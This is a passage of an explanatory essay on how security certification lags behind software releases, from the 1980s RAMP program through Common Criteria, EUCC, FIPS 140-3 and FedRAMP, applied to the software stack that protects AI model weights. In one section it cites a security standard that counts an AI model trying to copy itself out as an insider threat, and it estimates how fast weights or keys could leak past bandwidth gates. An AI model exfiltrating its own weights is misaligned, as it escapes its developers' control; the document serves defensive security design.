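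Formal proofs added more work at A1, since the vendor had to keep the specification matched to the code in every release. In 1995 the National Computer Security Center said it might use RAMP to lower a rating from A1 to B3 if a vendor no longer maintained its formal specifications. By 1998 the Center had ruled out any change of rating under RAMP, so a vendor that gave up its proofs would have needed a new evaluation even to get a B3.

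## How later certification schemes handle new versions

While the NCSC was revising RAMP, Britain set up a similar program. The UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme's *UK Certificate Maintenance Scheme* (1996) describes the same choice between old and new versions that buyers faced in the United States, and warns that "a certified, but obsolete, version" could itself have become insecure as new threats appeared.

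In Britain, licensed commercial laboratories did the evaluations and a government Certification Body issued the certificates. To maintain a certificate, a vendor wrote a maintenance plan, which a laboratory reviewed and the Certification Body approved. The vendor also appointed a Developer Security Analyst, who could be an outside consultant, to study how each change since the certified version affected security. The job closely resembled that of RAMP's Vendor Security Analyst, and if a product was in both programs, the British analyst could hand work to the American one.

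Unlike RAMP, the British scheme required no hearing before each release. Instead, a laboratory normally audited the vendor every year. A new version automatically counted as approved if the analyst's study showed that the changes stayed within agreed limits and the vendor was otherwise complying with the scheme, so the listing delay *m* in the lag model is close to zero.

The British scheme also limited how long a vendor could go without a new evaluation, normally to three years. Officials of the UK IT Security Evaluation and Certification Scheme thought that a product with several releases a year should go back to a laboratory annually. The evaluators would start from the analyst's records and concentrate on the riskiest changes. When the scheme was new, officials estimated that this would save 30 to 50 percent over earlier re-evaluations at E3, a middle grade of the European criteria.

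### Assurance continuity under the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and the European criteria. A group of governments accepts Common Criteria certificates through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Version 2.1 of the criteria came out in August 1999. Version 1.0 of the CCRA's joint rules for changed products, *Assurance Continuity* (2004), came out four and a half years later.

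The members have revised these rules several times. The CCRA's *Publications* lists version 3.1, dated 29 February 2024, as current. CSEC's *Assurance Continuity* (2025), the procedure of Sweden's certification body, is based on that version and offers vendors two routes, certificate maintenance and re-evaluation. The details below come from version 2.2, CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), which the Common Criteria Development Board maintained. It already had the same two routes, and the European Union's rules of December 2025 still separate minor from major changes in much the same way.

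In the board's terms, the certified product is the version that a laboratory evaluated. A changed product is any version that differs from it, such as a new release, a patched copy, or the same software on different hardware. When the authority that issued the certificate accepts a changed product, that version becomes a maintained product, and the original certificate covers it too.

To get a changed product accepted, the vendor writes an impact analysis report. The report identifies the baseline, meaning the certified version and all the evidence the evaluators received about it, and describes each change to the product or to the way the company develops it. For each change, the vendor goes through the assurance requirements one at a time to find which evidence the change affects, such as the design documents, manuals, tests or vulnerability analysis. The vendor then works out how to update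 that evidence and reruns tests where necessary. Finally, it classifies each change, and all the changes together, as minor or major, and gives its reasons.

The vendor can send this report only to the authority that issued the certificate. The authority discusses the report with the vendor until it is complete, and then decides whether the vendor has classified the changes correctly.

The CCDB classifies a change as minor or major by its effect on assurance, not its size. A change is minor if independent evaluators would not have to repeat any of their work, even if it touches many parts of the product. A change to a single line of code can be major. The board says there is no fixed method for telling minor changes from major ones, and offers examples.

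| Usually minor | Usually major |
|---|---|
| New hardware underneath the product, if the hardware was outside the evaluation and the interface stays the same | New hardware that also changes the interface |
| Corrections of grammar or layout in the documents | Adding or removing a security function that the vendor claims |
| A new product name | Adding or removing an assurance requirement |
| A different configuration management tool with no effect on other assurance measures | Several minor changes with a large combined effect |

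In another of the board's examples, a vendor rewrites source code in a product certified at EAL1, the lowest assurance level. Evaluators receive no evidence about source code at that level, so the change is minor as long as the remaining evidence still holds. The same rewrite might count as major if evaluators had studied the code. A certificate based on less evidence can therefore survive more changes, so knowing that a version is "maintained" is of little use to a buyer who doesn't also know how thorough the original evaluation was.

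A bug fix can count as either a minor or a major change. The CCDB notes that nobody can predict how much of a product a fix will alter or how it will affect assurance, which makes it hard for a vendor to promise customers that a repaired version will keep its certificate.

If the authority agrees that all the changes are minor, it adds the new version to the certificate's public listing in a maintenance addendum. It also publishes a short maintenance report describing the changes, but issues no new certificate. If the vendor has changed its development process, such as its office security or how it delivers the product, a laboratory first checks the affected measures.

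A major change requires a re-evaluation. A laboratory examines the new version and reuses any earlier results that still apply. The authority then issues a new certificate, and that version becomes the baseline for later changes. A vendor that has changed nearly everything can go straight to re-evaluation without an impact analysis.

In the US scheme, CCEVS, even a change of patch level can need this paperwork. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025) covers a move from patch level 0.3 to 0.4. The security target for level 0.3, the document that sets out what the vendor claims, is dated 9 September 2024, and CCEVS approved level 0.4 six months later, on 10 March 2025. Those dates don't show how much of the six months CCEVS spent on its review.

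Maintenance normally ends two years after certification, although the authority can lengthen or shorten this period. The CCRA applied the same period when it moved to a new edition of the criteria, so vendors with certificates under the old version, 3.1, can start maintenance or re-evaluation for up to two years after the initial certification.

A maintained version also keeps its original assurance without being checked against attacks discovered since the evaluation. A vendor that wants such a check can ask for a re-assessment, in which the original laboratory updates its vulnerability analysis of the unchanged product. If the product passes and the vendor publishes the report, the authority extends the certificate. If it fails, the vendor can publish the lower level that the product reached, and the certificate keeps its original dates. If the vendor publishes nothing after a failure,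 the authority archives the certificate. Under the CCDB rules of 2021, re-assessment was voluntary, so a vendor that expected a bad result did not have to request one.

### Assurance continuity compared with RAMP

Both procedures rely on the vendor to analyze its own changes, but they place the controls at different points.

| | RAMP for C2 and B1, 1995 rules | Assurance continuity, 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
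| Preparation | An approved plan and trained analysts | None beyond the evidence from the first evaluation |
| Changes the vendor can handle itself | Most, but seldom a new architecture | Minor changes only |
| Checks on the vendor | An audit at least once per cycle, and occasional inspections | The authority reviews the report; a laboratory checks changes to the development process |
| Decision | NSA management, after a Technical Review Board hearing | The authority that issued the certificate |
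| Time limit | None fixed | Usually two years |
| Published result | An entry on the Evaluated Products List | An addition to the listing and a description of the changes |

Under RAMP, a B1 vendor could add the mailbox call based on its own analysis. Under assurance continuity, the same change would probably count as major, because it adds a kind of object to the system's access rules, along with a new interface, new design documents and new tests. The vendor would then have to pay a laboratory to examine it.

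RAMP therefore demanded more from vendors at the start and gave them more freedom later. For an operating system with new features in every release, assurance continuity mostly helps with the patches between releases. If each release needs a re-evaluation of length *E*, the lag is again what the model predicted for repeated evaluations, though reusing old results should shorten *E*.

Assurance continuity handles gradual change better than RAMP, which had no objective limit on it. The CCDB requires vendors to measure every change against the certified version, and counts a set of minor changes as major if their combined effect is large. The two-year limit also restricts how long changes can accumulate. For example, if each release alters 5 percent of the modules at random and a new release comes out every six months, about 19 percent of the modules will differ from the evaluated ones after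 two years.

The weak point is the lack of regular audits like RAMP's. An authority reviewing an impact analysis report sees mainly what the vendor chose to describe, and the board assumes that authorities have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer". Such trust is a reasonable basis for accepting minor changes if the vendor has recognized the major ones.

### Patches under the European scheme

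The European Union has built assurance continuity into law. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) created the EUCC, a certification scheme based on the Common Criteria and open to products throughout the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reported the first certificates, from France, in April 2025, and the first certificate at "substantial", the lower of the scheme's two assurance levels, that July.

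An EUCC certificate normally lasts up to five years. The holder must ensure that any product it sells with reference to the certificate is "strictly identical" to the certified one. Without the scheme's rules on changes, this requirement would limit each certificate to one version, as the NCSC did with its ratings, and selling a patched product under the certificate would violate it. The Commission tightened those rules at the end of 2025.

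The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, in force since 29 December 2025, defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance expressed in the certificate. Its preamble gives the repair of an exploitable vulnerability as an example. The patches that users need most urgently therefore require a laboratory to look at the product again.

To avoid holding these patches back, the scheme lets a vendor have its patching process evaluated along with the product. The vendor describes how it develops and releases patches and how the product installs them. The laboratory checks that the product's patching mechanism matches the description and works as the vendor claims. It also checks that the evaluated part is separate enough from the rest that patches elsewhere cannot affect its security. After certification, the holder can apply a patch produced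 under that process and has five working days to take the required step.

| Type of patch | What the holder does within five working days | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only functions outside the evaluated part | Reports the patch to the certification body | None |
| Makes a minor change agreed in advance | Sends the patch to the laboratory for review | The certification body acts on a new version of the certificate and updates its report |
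| Repairs a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects on security | Sends the patch to the laboratory for re-evaluation, and may deploy it in the meantime | The certification body starts new certification work |

The last row matters most for version lag. Under the NCSC's rules, a customer who installed a security fix no longer had the rated version. Under the EUCC, customers can install a critical fix while the laboratory is still examining it. No evaluator has approved the fix at that point, but the vendor has declared it to the laboratory and delivered it through a mechanism that evaluators have tested.

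The European Commission set a deadline for the vendor's step but none for the laboratory's review or the new certificate. Certification can therefore still lag behind the product, although the vendor can release the repair before certification is complete.

A patch that makes a major change to fix a newly found vulnerability that is not critical takes a slower route. It goes through the certification body's ordinary review, which can include a re-evaluation. This priority is sensible for a laboratory with limited staff, but a vendor may want to collect several moderate fixes and submit them together, which leaves certified products with known flaws for longer. A patching process is optional, and a vendor that never had one evaluated must use the ordinary route for all its changes.

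Outside checks on EUCC products are less frequent than RAMP's were. National authorities must sample at least 4 percent of certificates each year, using a risk assessment to choose them. If the choice were random, a product with a five-year certificate would have about an 18 percent chance of being sampled in that time.

The EUCC is stricter about failed re-assessments than the international rules of 2021, which let a vendor keep its certificate if it published the lower level that the product had reached. Since the European Commission amended the EUCC in 2025, the certification body must withdraw the certificate after a failed re-assessment, though it may issue another with a different scope.

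### The American turn to narrow profiles

The United States has tried to shorten the evaluation itself. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs, oversees Common Criteria evaluations there. For some years it accepted products at the general assurance levels, where evaluators judged how well a vendor's documents and tests supported the claims the vendor chose to make. From about 2009 it moved to protection profiles, which each set security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or mobile devices. NIAP's profiles are fairly narrow and specify the tests a laboratory must carry out for each requirement.

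By 2014 NIAP held that a broad evaluation of a general-purpose operating system was not worth its cost. It still certifies operating systems, but against a limited profile that covers functions such as logins, file permissions, encryption, logging and trusted updates. The profile does not require labels or mandatory access control, so certification under it does not address the problem that B-class systems were meant to solve.

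The NCSC's long disputes over what its requirements meant help explain the decision. If the authority writes the tests beforehand, most such arguments happen once, while it drafts the profile. Laboratories can then give vendors a firm price and date.

NIAP has expected laboratories to finish a profile-based evaluation within 180 days. In the lag model, with *E* at 6 months, a vendor that starts the evaluation two months before release gets its certificate four months after release. If the vendor releases a new version every six months, the certified version is still current when the certificate is issued. In the earlier example, with a three-year evaluation, the certified version was four releases behind.

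The 180 days begin when NIAP accepts the product into evaluation. Vendors often prepare their documents and run the tests privately beforehand, so the figure leaves out much of the effort, as the NCSC's figures did after it introduced the IPTR, a readiness review. But preparation done before release, while developers are still finishing the code, does not delay the certificate.

Evaluators learn less about a product when they test it against a profile. The laboratory runs the profile's tests to check whether the listed functions behave as required, and it searches public sources for known vulnerabilities. It could easily miss programming mistakes like those the Multics evaluators found by reading the code. It also does not measure covert channels, judge whether the security kernel is small enough to analyze, or compare the design with a formal model.

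Few products had the scrutiny that Multics did, though, and a modern general-purpose operating system is far too large for a team to read page by page. The realistic alternative to a narrow profile was a moderate-level evaluation based largely on documents. The NCSC's experience at C2 and B1 suggests that such an evaluation took a year or more and still missed many coding errors. NIAP probably gave up little assurance by abandoning those evaluations. The greater harm was that vendors of general-purpose systems lost a reason to aim for higher assurance.

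Profiles also affect maintenance. Some require "exact compliance", meaning that the vendor's claims must match the profile precisely. For these, the CCDB treats even an editorial change to a product's stated security objectives as major. According to the consultancy Corsec's summary of a NIAP update in *Common Criteria Updates*, NIAP rewrote its guidance to fit profile-based evaluations but kept the same process for choosing between maintenance and re-evaluation.

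### Cryptographic modules and cloud services

A product can have a current Common Criteria certificate and still depend on a component with an out-of-date validation. A cryptographic module is the part of a product that encrypts data and manages keys. US agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive unclassified information must use modules validated under a federal standard, FIPS 140, whose current edition is FIPS 140-3. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation program with its Canadian partner.

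A private laboratory tests the module and sends a report to the government, where the report waits for a reviewer. In 2024 and 2025, waits of more than a year were common. If a vendor releases a module on the day the laboratory files its report, and then updates the module every three months, a twelve-month wait leaves the validated version four releases behind. The delay came at the step that still depended on government staff, as it had at the NCSC.

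A FIPS certificate names the module's version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it. When the vendor patches the module, the new version is not validated until the laboratory submits the change and the program updates the certificate. A shorter procedure, with fewer tests, covers fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities. Until it is complete, an agency faces the choice that Hammer described in 1989, between a validated module with a known vulnerability and a patched module that is not validated.

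The idea of a rated version is harder to apply to cloud services, because a provider may change its service many times a day. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves such services for US agencies. Traditionally, an independent assessor examined the service before approval and again each year, and the provider reported vulnerabilities monthly. Providers generally needed approval before making a significant change, so new features could reach commercial customers well before federal ones.

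In 2025 FedRAMP began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x. Providers are supposed to use continual automated checks to show that their security measures work, and to rely much less on long written descriptions. FedRAMP also published a rule on significant changes that replaces most advance approvals with notices. Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patching, need no notice. Providers report adaptive changes, which are modest adjustments to the existing service, after making them. They must announce transformative changes, which alter the service's risks or add major functions, before starting them. Moving a service to a higher security category still requires a new assessment.

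This brings FedRAMP closer to RAMP than to the Common Criteria, because approval mainly covers how the provider manages changes. It goes further than RAMP by letting most changes reach customers without prior outside review. It also has RAMP's main weakness, since the provider decides how to categorize each change. If the provider mistakes a transformative change for a routine one, agencies receive no notice and will learn of the mistake only if the automated checks or the next assessor catch it.

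## What certification lag means for the software that holds model weights

The methods of the 1980s are unusually well suited to protecting the weights of large AI models. Weights are the long list of numbers, produced by training, that determines how a model behaves. Companies store them as files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model without paying for the training. The thief could be an employee with legitimate access or an outsider who has taken over a program. Ordinary file permissions stop neither, for the same reason they could not stop the Trojan horse at the Pentagon. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker noted that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops, though companies will probably confine them to data centers over time.

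Under mandatory access control, the company would label the weight files High and the internet, e-mail and employees' laptops Low. A program that loads the weights would have to run at High, and the write condition would then keep it from sending anything to a Low destination. An employee could still run experiments, and an attacker who took over the program could still do whatever the program could, but neither could carry the files out.

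The model's answers are the exception, because customers are at Low. The program that passes the answers down to them needs permission to break the rule. That program is a trusted process in the 1980s sense, and it weakens the security argument for the whole system as trusted processes did then.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, reach a similar result by separating machines. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the top of a scale from a 2024 report by the research institute RAND and means protection that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

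The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", zones of an isolated network where only approved and signed code may run and outgoing bandwidth is physically limited. Nobody may write code interactively inside an enclave, and experiments that AI models write and run themselves go to confined machines elsewhere on the network. Thiergart and colleagues also count a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider.

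### The layers underneath

Whichever design a company chooses, its rules depend on a stack of software that it mostly did not write.

| Layer | What it does | What an attacker gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Starts the machine and checks the software that loads next | A way to load an altered system beneath every other check |
| Hypervisor | Keeps virtual machines on one computer apart | The memory of other virtual machines |
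| Linux kernel | Enforces permissions and labels | The power to ignore both |
| GPU driver | Runs partly inside the kernel and moves weights into the memory of the processors that run the model | Kernel privileges |
| Container runtime | Starts each program with a restricted set of rights | A program with more rights than it should have |
| Serving framework | Loads the weights and answers requests | The weights, within limits that lower layers still enforce |
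| Training framework | Reads and rewrites the weights during training | The same, plus the ability to alter the model |

The five lower layers belong to the TCB on any reading of the Orange Book, because a fault in one of them can defeat the policy. The two frameworks require less trust because, if the labels hold, a hostile serving program can read the weights but cannot send them anywhere. This protection is the main attraction of mandatory access control for this use.

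This TCB is far larger than the B3 ideal, which is a TCB small enough to analyze thoroughly. The Linux kernel alone has more than 41 million lines of source code, according to it-daily's *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026), although any one machine uses only part of it.

### How fast the layers change

Among the layers with good public figures, vLLM, an open-source serving framework, changes fastest. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports a release every two weeks since November 2025. In June 2026 the project merged 1,918 changes, about 64 a day. Each release consists of 7 installable packages and 11 container images for different processors and supporting software. Under the NCSC's rule that a rating covers one release in one configuration, these would count as 18 products every two weeks, or about 470 a year.

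The same version of vLLM's code could once produce different software on different days, because the build automatically picked up updates to libraries that vLLM depends on. A test could pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday with no relevant change to vLLM's own code. The project now locks the version of every package in its tests, a form of configuration management that the NCSC would have recognized.

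PyTorch, the framework that many companies use for training, changes more slowly but is speeding up. The *PyTorch 2.10 Release Blog* (PyTorch, 2026) announced a move from quarterly releases to one every two months. For version 2.14, due on 2 September 2026, PyTorch's release schedule (2026) shortens the time between creating the release branch and shipping to about three weeks. In the lag model, those three weeks are roughly the head start *L* an evaluator could have without delaying the release.

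New versions of the Linux kernel appear every nine or ten weeks, and the number of security fixes in each has risen sharply. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, counts fixes by CVE, an identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. According to his figures, reported by it-daily, kernels in the 6.x series fixed about 500 CVEs per version. Linux 7.0 passed 1,000, 7.2 reached 1,500, and by 1 September 2026 the count was close to 2,000. Most of the new reports are low priority and concern old driver code that few people use.

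The UAE Cyber Security Council relayed a set of GPU driver security fixes from NVIDIA in January 2026 and another in May. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 vulnerabilities in the May set. The worst, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, lets a program on a Linux machine gain higher privileges and run its own code. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for research, told its sites to patch shared machines first and warned that some updates would require restarting workloads or rebooting. NVIDIA fixed two of its serving programs, Triton Inference Server and TensorRT-LLM, at the same time.

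The hypervisor often changes with the kernel, because KVM, which many Linux data centers use, is part of the Linux kernel. Container runtimes rely on kernel features for most of their isolation, so a kernel flaw can break that isolation even when the runtime has not changed.

### The lag at current certification times

NIAP expects laboratories to finish a Common Criteria evaluation within 180 days. Suppose a laboratory starts on the day a version ships and meets that target, and the vendor then submits its newest version for the next evaluation. New versions of the GPU driver ship least often and new versions of vLLM most often, with the kernel in between.

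| Layer | Days between releases | Newer releases when the certificate arrives | Newer releases just before the next certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver (security updates only) | about 120 | 1 | 2 |
| Linux kernel | about 66 | 2 | 5 |
| vLLM | 14 | 12 | 25 |

The wait for a fix is the same in every layer, but some layers have more fixes waiting than others. If a vendor publishes a fix during an evaluation, the fix has to wait for the next evaluation, so it reaches the certified version between six months and a year after publication.

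The certified driver would lack 14 fixes when its certificate arrives. If later sets of fixes resemble the one from May, it would lack 28 just before the next certificate. Some of these fixes affect only Windows or cloud gaming.

The kernel has far more. AKAOMA's *linux CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*, an unofficial tracker, counted 3,158 Linux CVEs in the year to 8 May 2026, or about 1,560 in 180 days. At nearly 2,000 per kernel version, there would be about 5,500 in the same period. Kroah-Hartman estimates in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, posted to a security mailing list as Greg KH (2026), that a normal system needs to consider only about a tenth of the CVEs, because it does not use the files that the others affect. That still leaves 156 to 550 fixes by the day of the certificate.

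There is no comparable count of security fixes for vLLM, but at June's pace its developers would merge about 11,500 changes of all kinds in 180 days.

Cryptographic modules, which a company would use to protect the keys to its weights, go through the separate FIPS 140-3 program. Its queue has shortened. Lawlor (2025), speaking for the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in the government's process in September 2025 and about 15 people to handle them. He reported that the program aimed for a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and none by the middle of 2026. NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 30 November 2026 has 181 modules, 13 of them waiting for a review to start. Nine of the 13 had joined in the previous five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from one manufacturer, had waited since 2025. A laboratory has to pay a fee before review can begin, so NIST may not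 have caused the delay.

A review can take months once it starts. SafeLogic, which sells cryptographic software, submitted a module on 19 May 2026, and Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected approval before the end of the year. NIST still listed the module at the stage of resolving reviewers' comments in late November, six months after submission.

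ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives a much longer estimate of 18 to 30 months, including preparation and laboratory testing, for hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that hold keys. ABI Research also put the wait before review at close to two years, which no longer matches NIST's list.

A company can also replace a module before its first version has a certificate. Go, the programming language used to write Docker and Kubernetes, has its own cryptographic module. According to Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 February update* (2026), version 1.0.0 of the module entered review on 4 December 2025 and had received no comments by 21 February 2026. By then version 1.26.0 had shipped with a new release of the language. That version's submission was waiting for a separate certificate for its source of randomness.

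### Certifying only a small core

A company could seek certificates for a few components that rarely change and design the rest so that its faults do little harm. The certified components would be the device that holds the keys, the hypervisor and the gate through which data leaves. Thiergart and colleagues come closest to this, with minimal software in the enclaves, a bandwidth limit at the enclaves' boundary, and FIPS-validated devices to encrypt links between buildings. They want two such devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the link.

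Confidential computing uses hardware for the same purpose. The processor protects a virtual machine's memory from the host computer and signs an attestation, a statement of which software it has started. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes sending weights in encrypted form, so that they are unusable until they reach a machine that has proved its identity with an attestation. Irregular, a security company that wrote a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, considers the technique a promising part of protecting weights at RAND's two highest security levels.

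NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* explains that administrators of the host, hypervisor, storage and network should not be able to see the weights through their normal control of the platform. Those layers then no longer need to be trusted to keep the weights secret, so an operator can patch them at any time without invalidating the argument that the weights are safe. This considerably reduces the problem of version lag.

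But the serving framework, the fastest-changing layer in the stack, runs inside the protected machine and has full access to the weights in readable form. NVIDIA excludes vulnerable serving code from what its design protects against, so only the gate can contain the framework. NVIDIA also excludes side channels, physical attack and a dishonest administrator of the keys.

How well a gate can do this depends on the size of the weights. Suppose they fill one terabyte. At ten characters a second, the rate of the Multics leak, copying them would take about 3,200 years. A service that produces a billion words a day sends out about 6 gigabytes of text. If the gate allows 10 gigabytes a day, a thief can use the other 4 and needs 250 days to copy the weights, during which somebody may notice. If it allows 100 gigabytes a day, the copy takes less than 11 days.

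Encryption keys are easier to leak than the weights because they are much smaller. The Multics leak could pass a 256-bit key in about three seconds, and a thief with the key needs only a copy of the encrypted files. Evaluators should therefore focus on covert channels around the key device, where a leak of a few bytes is enough to expose a key. At the enclave's boundary, a simple limit on volume can provide much of the protection.

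Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell processors depends on a protected area of the computer's main processor, but want the AI processor to enforce it alone. Manufacturers need years to add such features, so a certificate for today's core would cover a design that doesn't meet this requirement. The bandwidth limit may also make it impossible to train one model across several sites, because larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media.

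Approving programs one at a time also allows what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to extract data that none of them would release alone. RAMP analysts had the same problem with pairs of changes. One proposed remedy is to run only large fixed programs whose combined behavior somebody has checked, but these are harder to change.

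Certification can lag behind even a core that changes slowly. If a key device gets a new version every two years and each certificate arrives a year after release, the current version is certified only half the time.

### Extending certificates by analyzing changes

A company or its suppliers could instead certify one version of each layer and have trained analysts justify every later change, as vendors did under RAMP. Recent guidance on securing weights offers little direct support for this approach. Thiergart and colleagues include a general NIST control under which an organization assesses a component before accepting, modifying or updating it, but their own instructions for that control concern samples of AI processors.

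The kernel is the best candidate because a program can do the initial screening. Kroah-Hartman recommends comparing the files that a fix changes with the files that a company uses, and notes that many commercial Linux distributors already do something like this for their customers. RAMP analysts did the same kind of screening by hand when they decided whether a change affected the TCB. If a version has 2,000 fixes, screening leaves about 200, which reduces the pairs that might conflict from about two million to 19,900. That is still too many to check individually. Screening rules out code that a machine never runs, but analysts still have to study how the remaining changes affect each other.

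A large company could afford the labor, even for vLLM. At June's pace, a two-week release contains about 900 changes. At 15 minutes each, reading them all would take 225 hours, which three full-time analysts could do in two weeks.

Outside approval is harder to fit between releases. With the six-week delay in RAMP's 1995 rules, the current GPU driver would have a certificate about 65 percent of the time and the current kernel about 37 percent. The current version of vLLM would never have one, because two more releases would have appeared before the approval. Analysis of changes can therefore keep the certification of a driver or a kernel nearly up to date, but doing the same for a framework released every two weeks would require removing the outside approval, which is much of the reason to believe the result.

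### Certifying the developer's process

Certifiers could examine how a team builds and tests software, then require ongoing evidence instead of deciding on each release. FedRAMP has moved in this direction for cloud services. Thiergart and colleagues adopt a NIST control that requires developers to test throughout development, keep evidence of the results and follow a verifiable process for repairing flaws. *AI Integrity: Defending Against Backdoors and Secret Loyalties* (2026) proposes that NIST and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write voluntary standards for AI developers. These would cover tracking model versions, requiring approval by more than one person, monitoring for insider threats and checking that nobody has altered the weights.

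This approach is attractive because evidence can appear on the same day as the release. vLLM's release process illustrates how this could work. The release manager picks the version with the best recent test results, and each candidate has to pass the full set of tests, a speed benchmark and a check of the model's accuracy. The team records results for each candidate, so it can trace a problem to a few dozen changes. If no candidate qualifies by the end of the week, the team delays the release.

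Two problems reached users anyway in May 2026. Version 0.20.0 broke one model on some NVIDIA hardware and made another very slow on a different machine, and the team had to issue two emergency repairs within days. The team had no benchmarking system at the time and has since built one, but by July 2026 it did not yet cover the hardware on which the second model had slowed down. Tests find the kinds of fault people thought to test for, and none of vLLM's three gates checks for security flaws. Luu also acknowledges that the team cannot yet be sure its tests exercise every part of the code.

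Partner companies supply much of the hardware used to test vLLM, and many run it themselves without giving the project access. This makes wide testing affordable, but it would also create a difficulty for a certifier, because some of the evidence would come from computers the project does not control.

Process certification also has RAMP's weakness of depending on the honesty and skill of the people being examined. But RAMP began with a full evaluation of the product. A company that certifies only its process has no such baseline, so the evidence can show that the software has not become worse without showing that it was good to begin with.

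### Staying on the certified version

A company could also run an old certified version and accept the known flaws. None of the security specialists discussed here recommends this, but some operators evidently consider it. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for servers at a financial company asked whether the May driver fix was mandatory. The servers had no outside connection, and an attacker could use the flaw only from the machine itself.

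The strongest case for waiting is that an isolated network removes most attackers, while a patch can itself cause failures and downtime. A site with no outside users that trusts everyone with access might reasonably put off a driver update until its next planned maintenance.

The argument fails for model weights because an employee with an account, or an outsider who controls a serving program, can already run code on the machine, which is all the driver flaw requires. With kernel privileges, that attacker can turn off the labels meant to keep the weights in. The bandwidth limit would still apply if it were in separate hardware.

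Old versions also become more dangerous with time, since attackers can learn from each published fix where to look. Sasson, a security expert cited by it-daily, says attackers can scan the same code with the same AI tools for a few cents per million tokens (units of text). The certificate itself may also expire. Lawlor noted that every certificate under FIPS 140-2, the previous edition of the cryptographic standard, would expire on 22 September 2026, whether or not a replacement was ready.

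Greg KH expects laws and insurers to end the practice of patching only after a vulnerability makes the news. He refers to the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security duties for products sold in the EU. The act therefore puts more pressure on a company's suppliers than on the company's internal servers.

### Whether AI shortens or lengthens the lag

AI tools already make more work for the people who maintain these layers. PyTorch's triage group, which assigns outside contributions to reviewers, reported in *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026) that it was receiving many more proposed changes and was under much more pressure. PyTorch's playbook for AI coding (2026) bars AI-generated code from the main project unless a person has reviewed it. It also warns that large numbers of AI-written fixes add to reviewers' work, so people should first agree that the fixes are worth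 the time.

The number of changes that PyTorch accepts has risen much less. Version 2.10 contained 4,160 changes after a quarterly cycle, or nearly 1,400 a month. Version 2.14 contained 2,995, according to the release notice copied in the PyTorch Korea User Group's *PyTorch 2.14 출시 공지* (2026), or about 1,500 a month on a two-month cycle. The dates are approximate, but the comparison suggests that human review still limits how fast the framework changes. If so, a certifier has more time than the volume of AI-written code implies, at least until projects relax the rule on review.

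AI has a larger effect on finding flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and other major open-source projects. Kroah-Hartman wrote in July 2026 that the number of flaws found by language models was still rising and that catching up would take at least 18 months. He had published more than 400 CVEs that Sunday, after conferences and vacations had put him weeks behind on reviews.

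These flaws were in the code all along, including any certified version. Finding them improves security in the long run, but it makes lag more dangerous in the meantime, because a certified version now has far more publicly known holes. Fixes per kernel version have roughly quadrupled, so certifiers would have to cut the lag from 180 days to 45 to keep the number of waiting fixes where it used to be.

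Some of the same tools could speed up evaluation. Much of the search for flaws in Multics consisted of reading code for known kinds of mistake, which AI models now do at scale. They could also do some of an analyst's routine work. Every night an AI tool at vLLM runs the full test suite, reads the logs of new failures, searches the latest changes for the cause and drafts a reversal for a maintainer to approve. It produces about 1.5 such proposals a day and correctly identifies both the failure and the change that caused it about 70 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to give a reviewer a starting point, but too unreliable to certify a system without further checking.

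it-daily describes a similar adjustment among kernel developers, who have automated more of the sorting and reviewing of reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, uses Google's Gemini model to help with debugging and to summarize proposed changes. Maintainers have also deleted old code that attracted reports and had few users, which makes the kernel smaller and leaves less to evaluate.

AI assistance could help a small core most with formal proof. Adding a new kind of object, like the mailbox in the RAMP example, means repeating the proof for every existing operation. If an AI model writes those proofs, a small and well-understood program can check them, so nobody has to trust the model. Developers could then change a key device or a gate more often and still have a current proof of its design. People would still have to decide whether the specification is correct, and a proof about software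 does not show how much information a new processor leaks through timing.

In the lag model, AI reduces the lag only if evaluation time *E* falls faster than release interval *R*. If AI halves the evaluation of vLLM to 90 days and its developers start releasing every week, the certified version is still 12 releases behind when its certificate arrives. Discovery of flaws has already sped up, but the evidence of faster review comes mostly from tools that assist people. For now, AI is probably making the lag worse in the kernel.

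### Where the comparison with the 1980s breaks down

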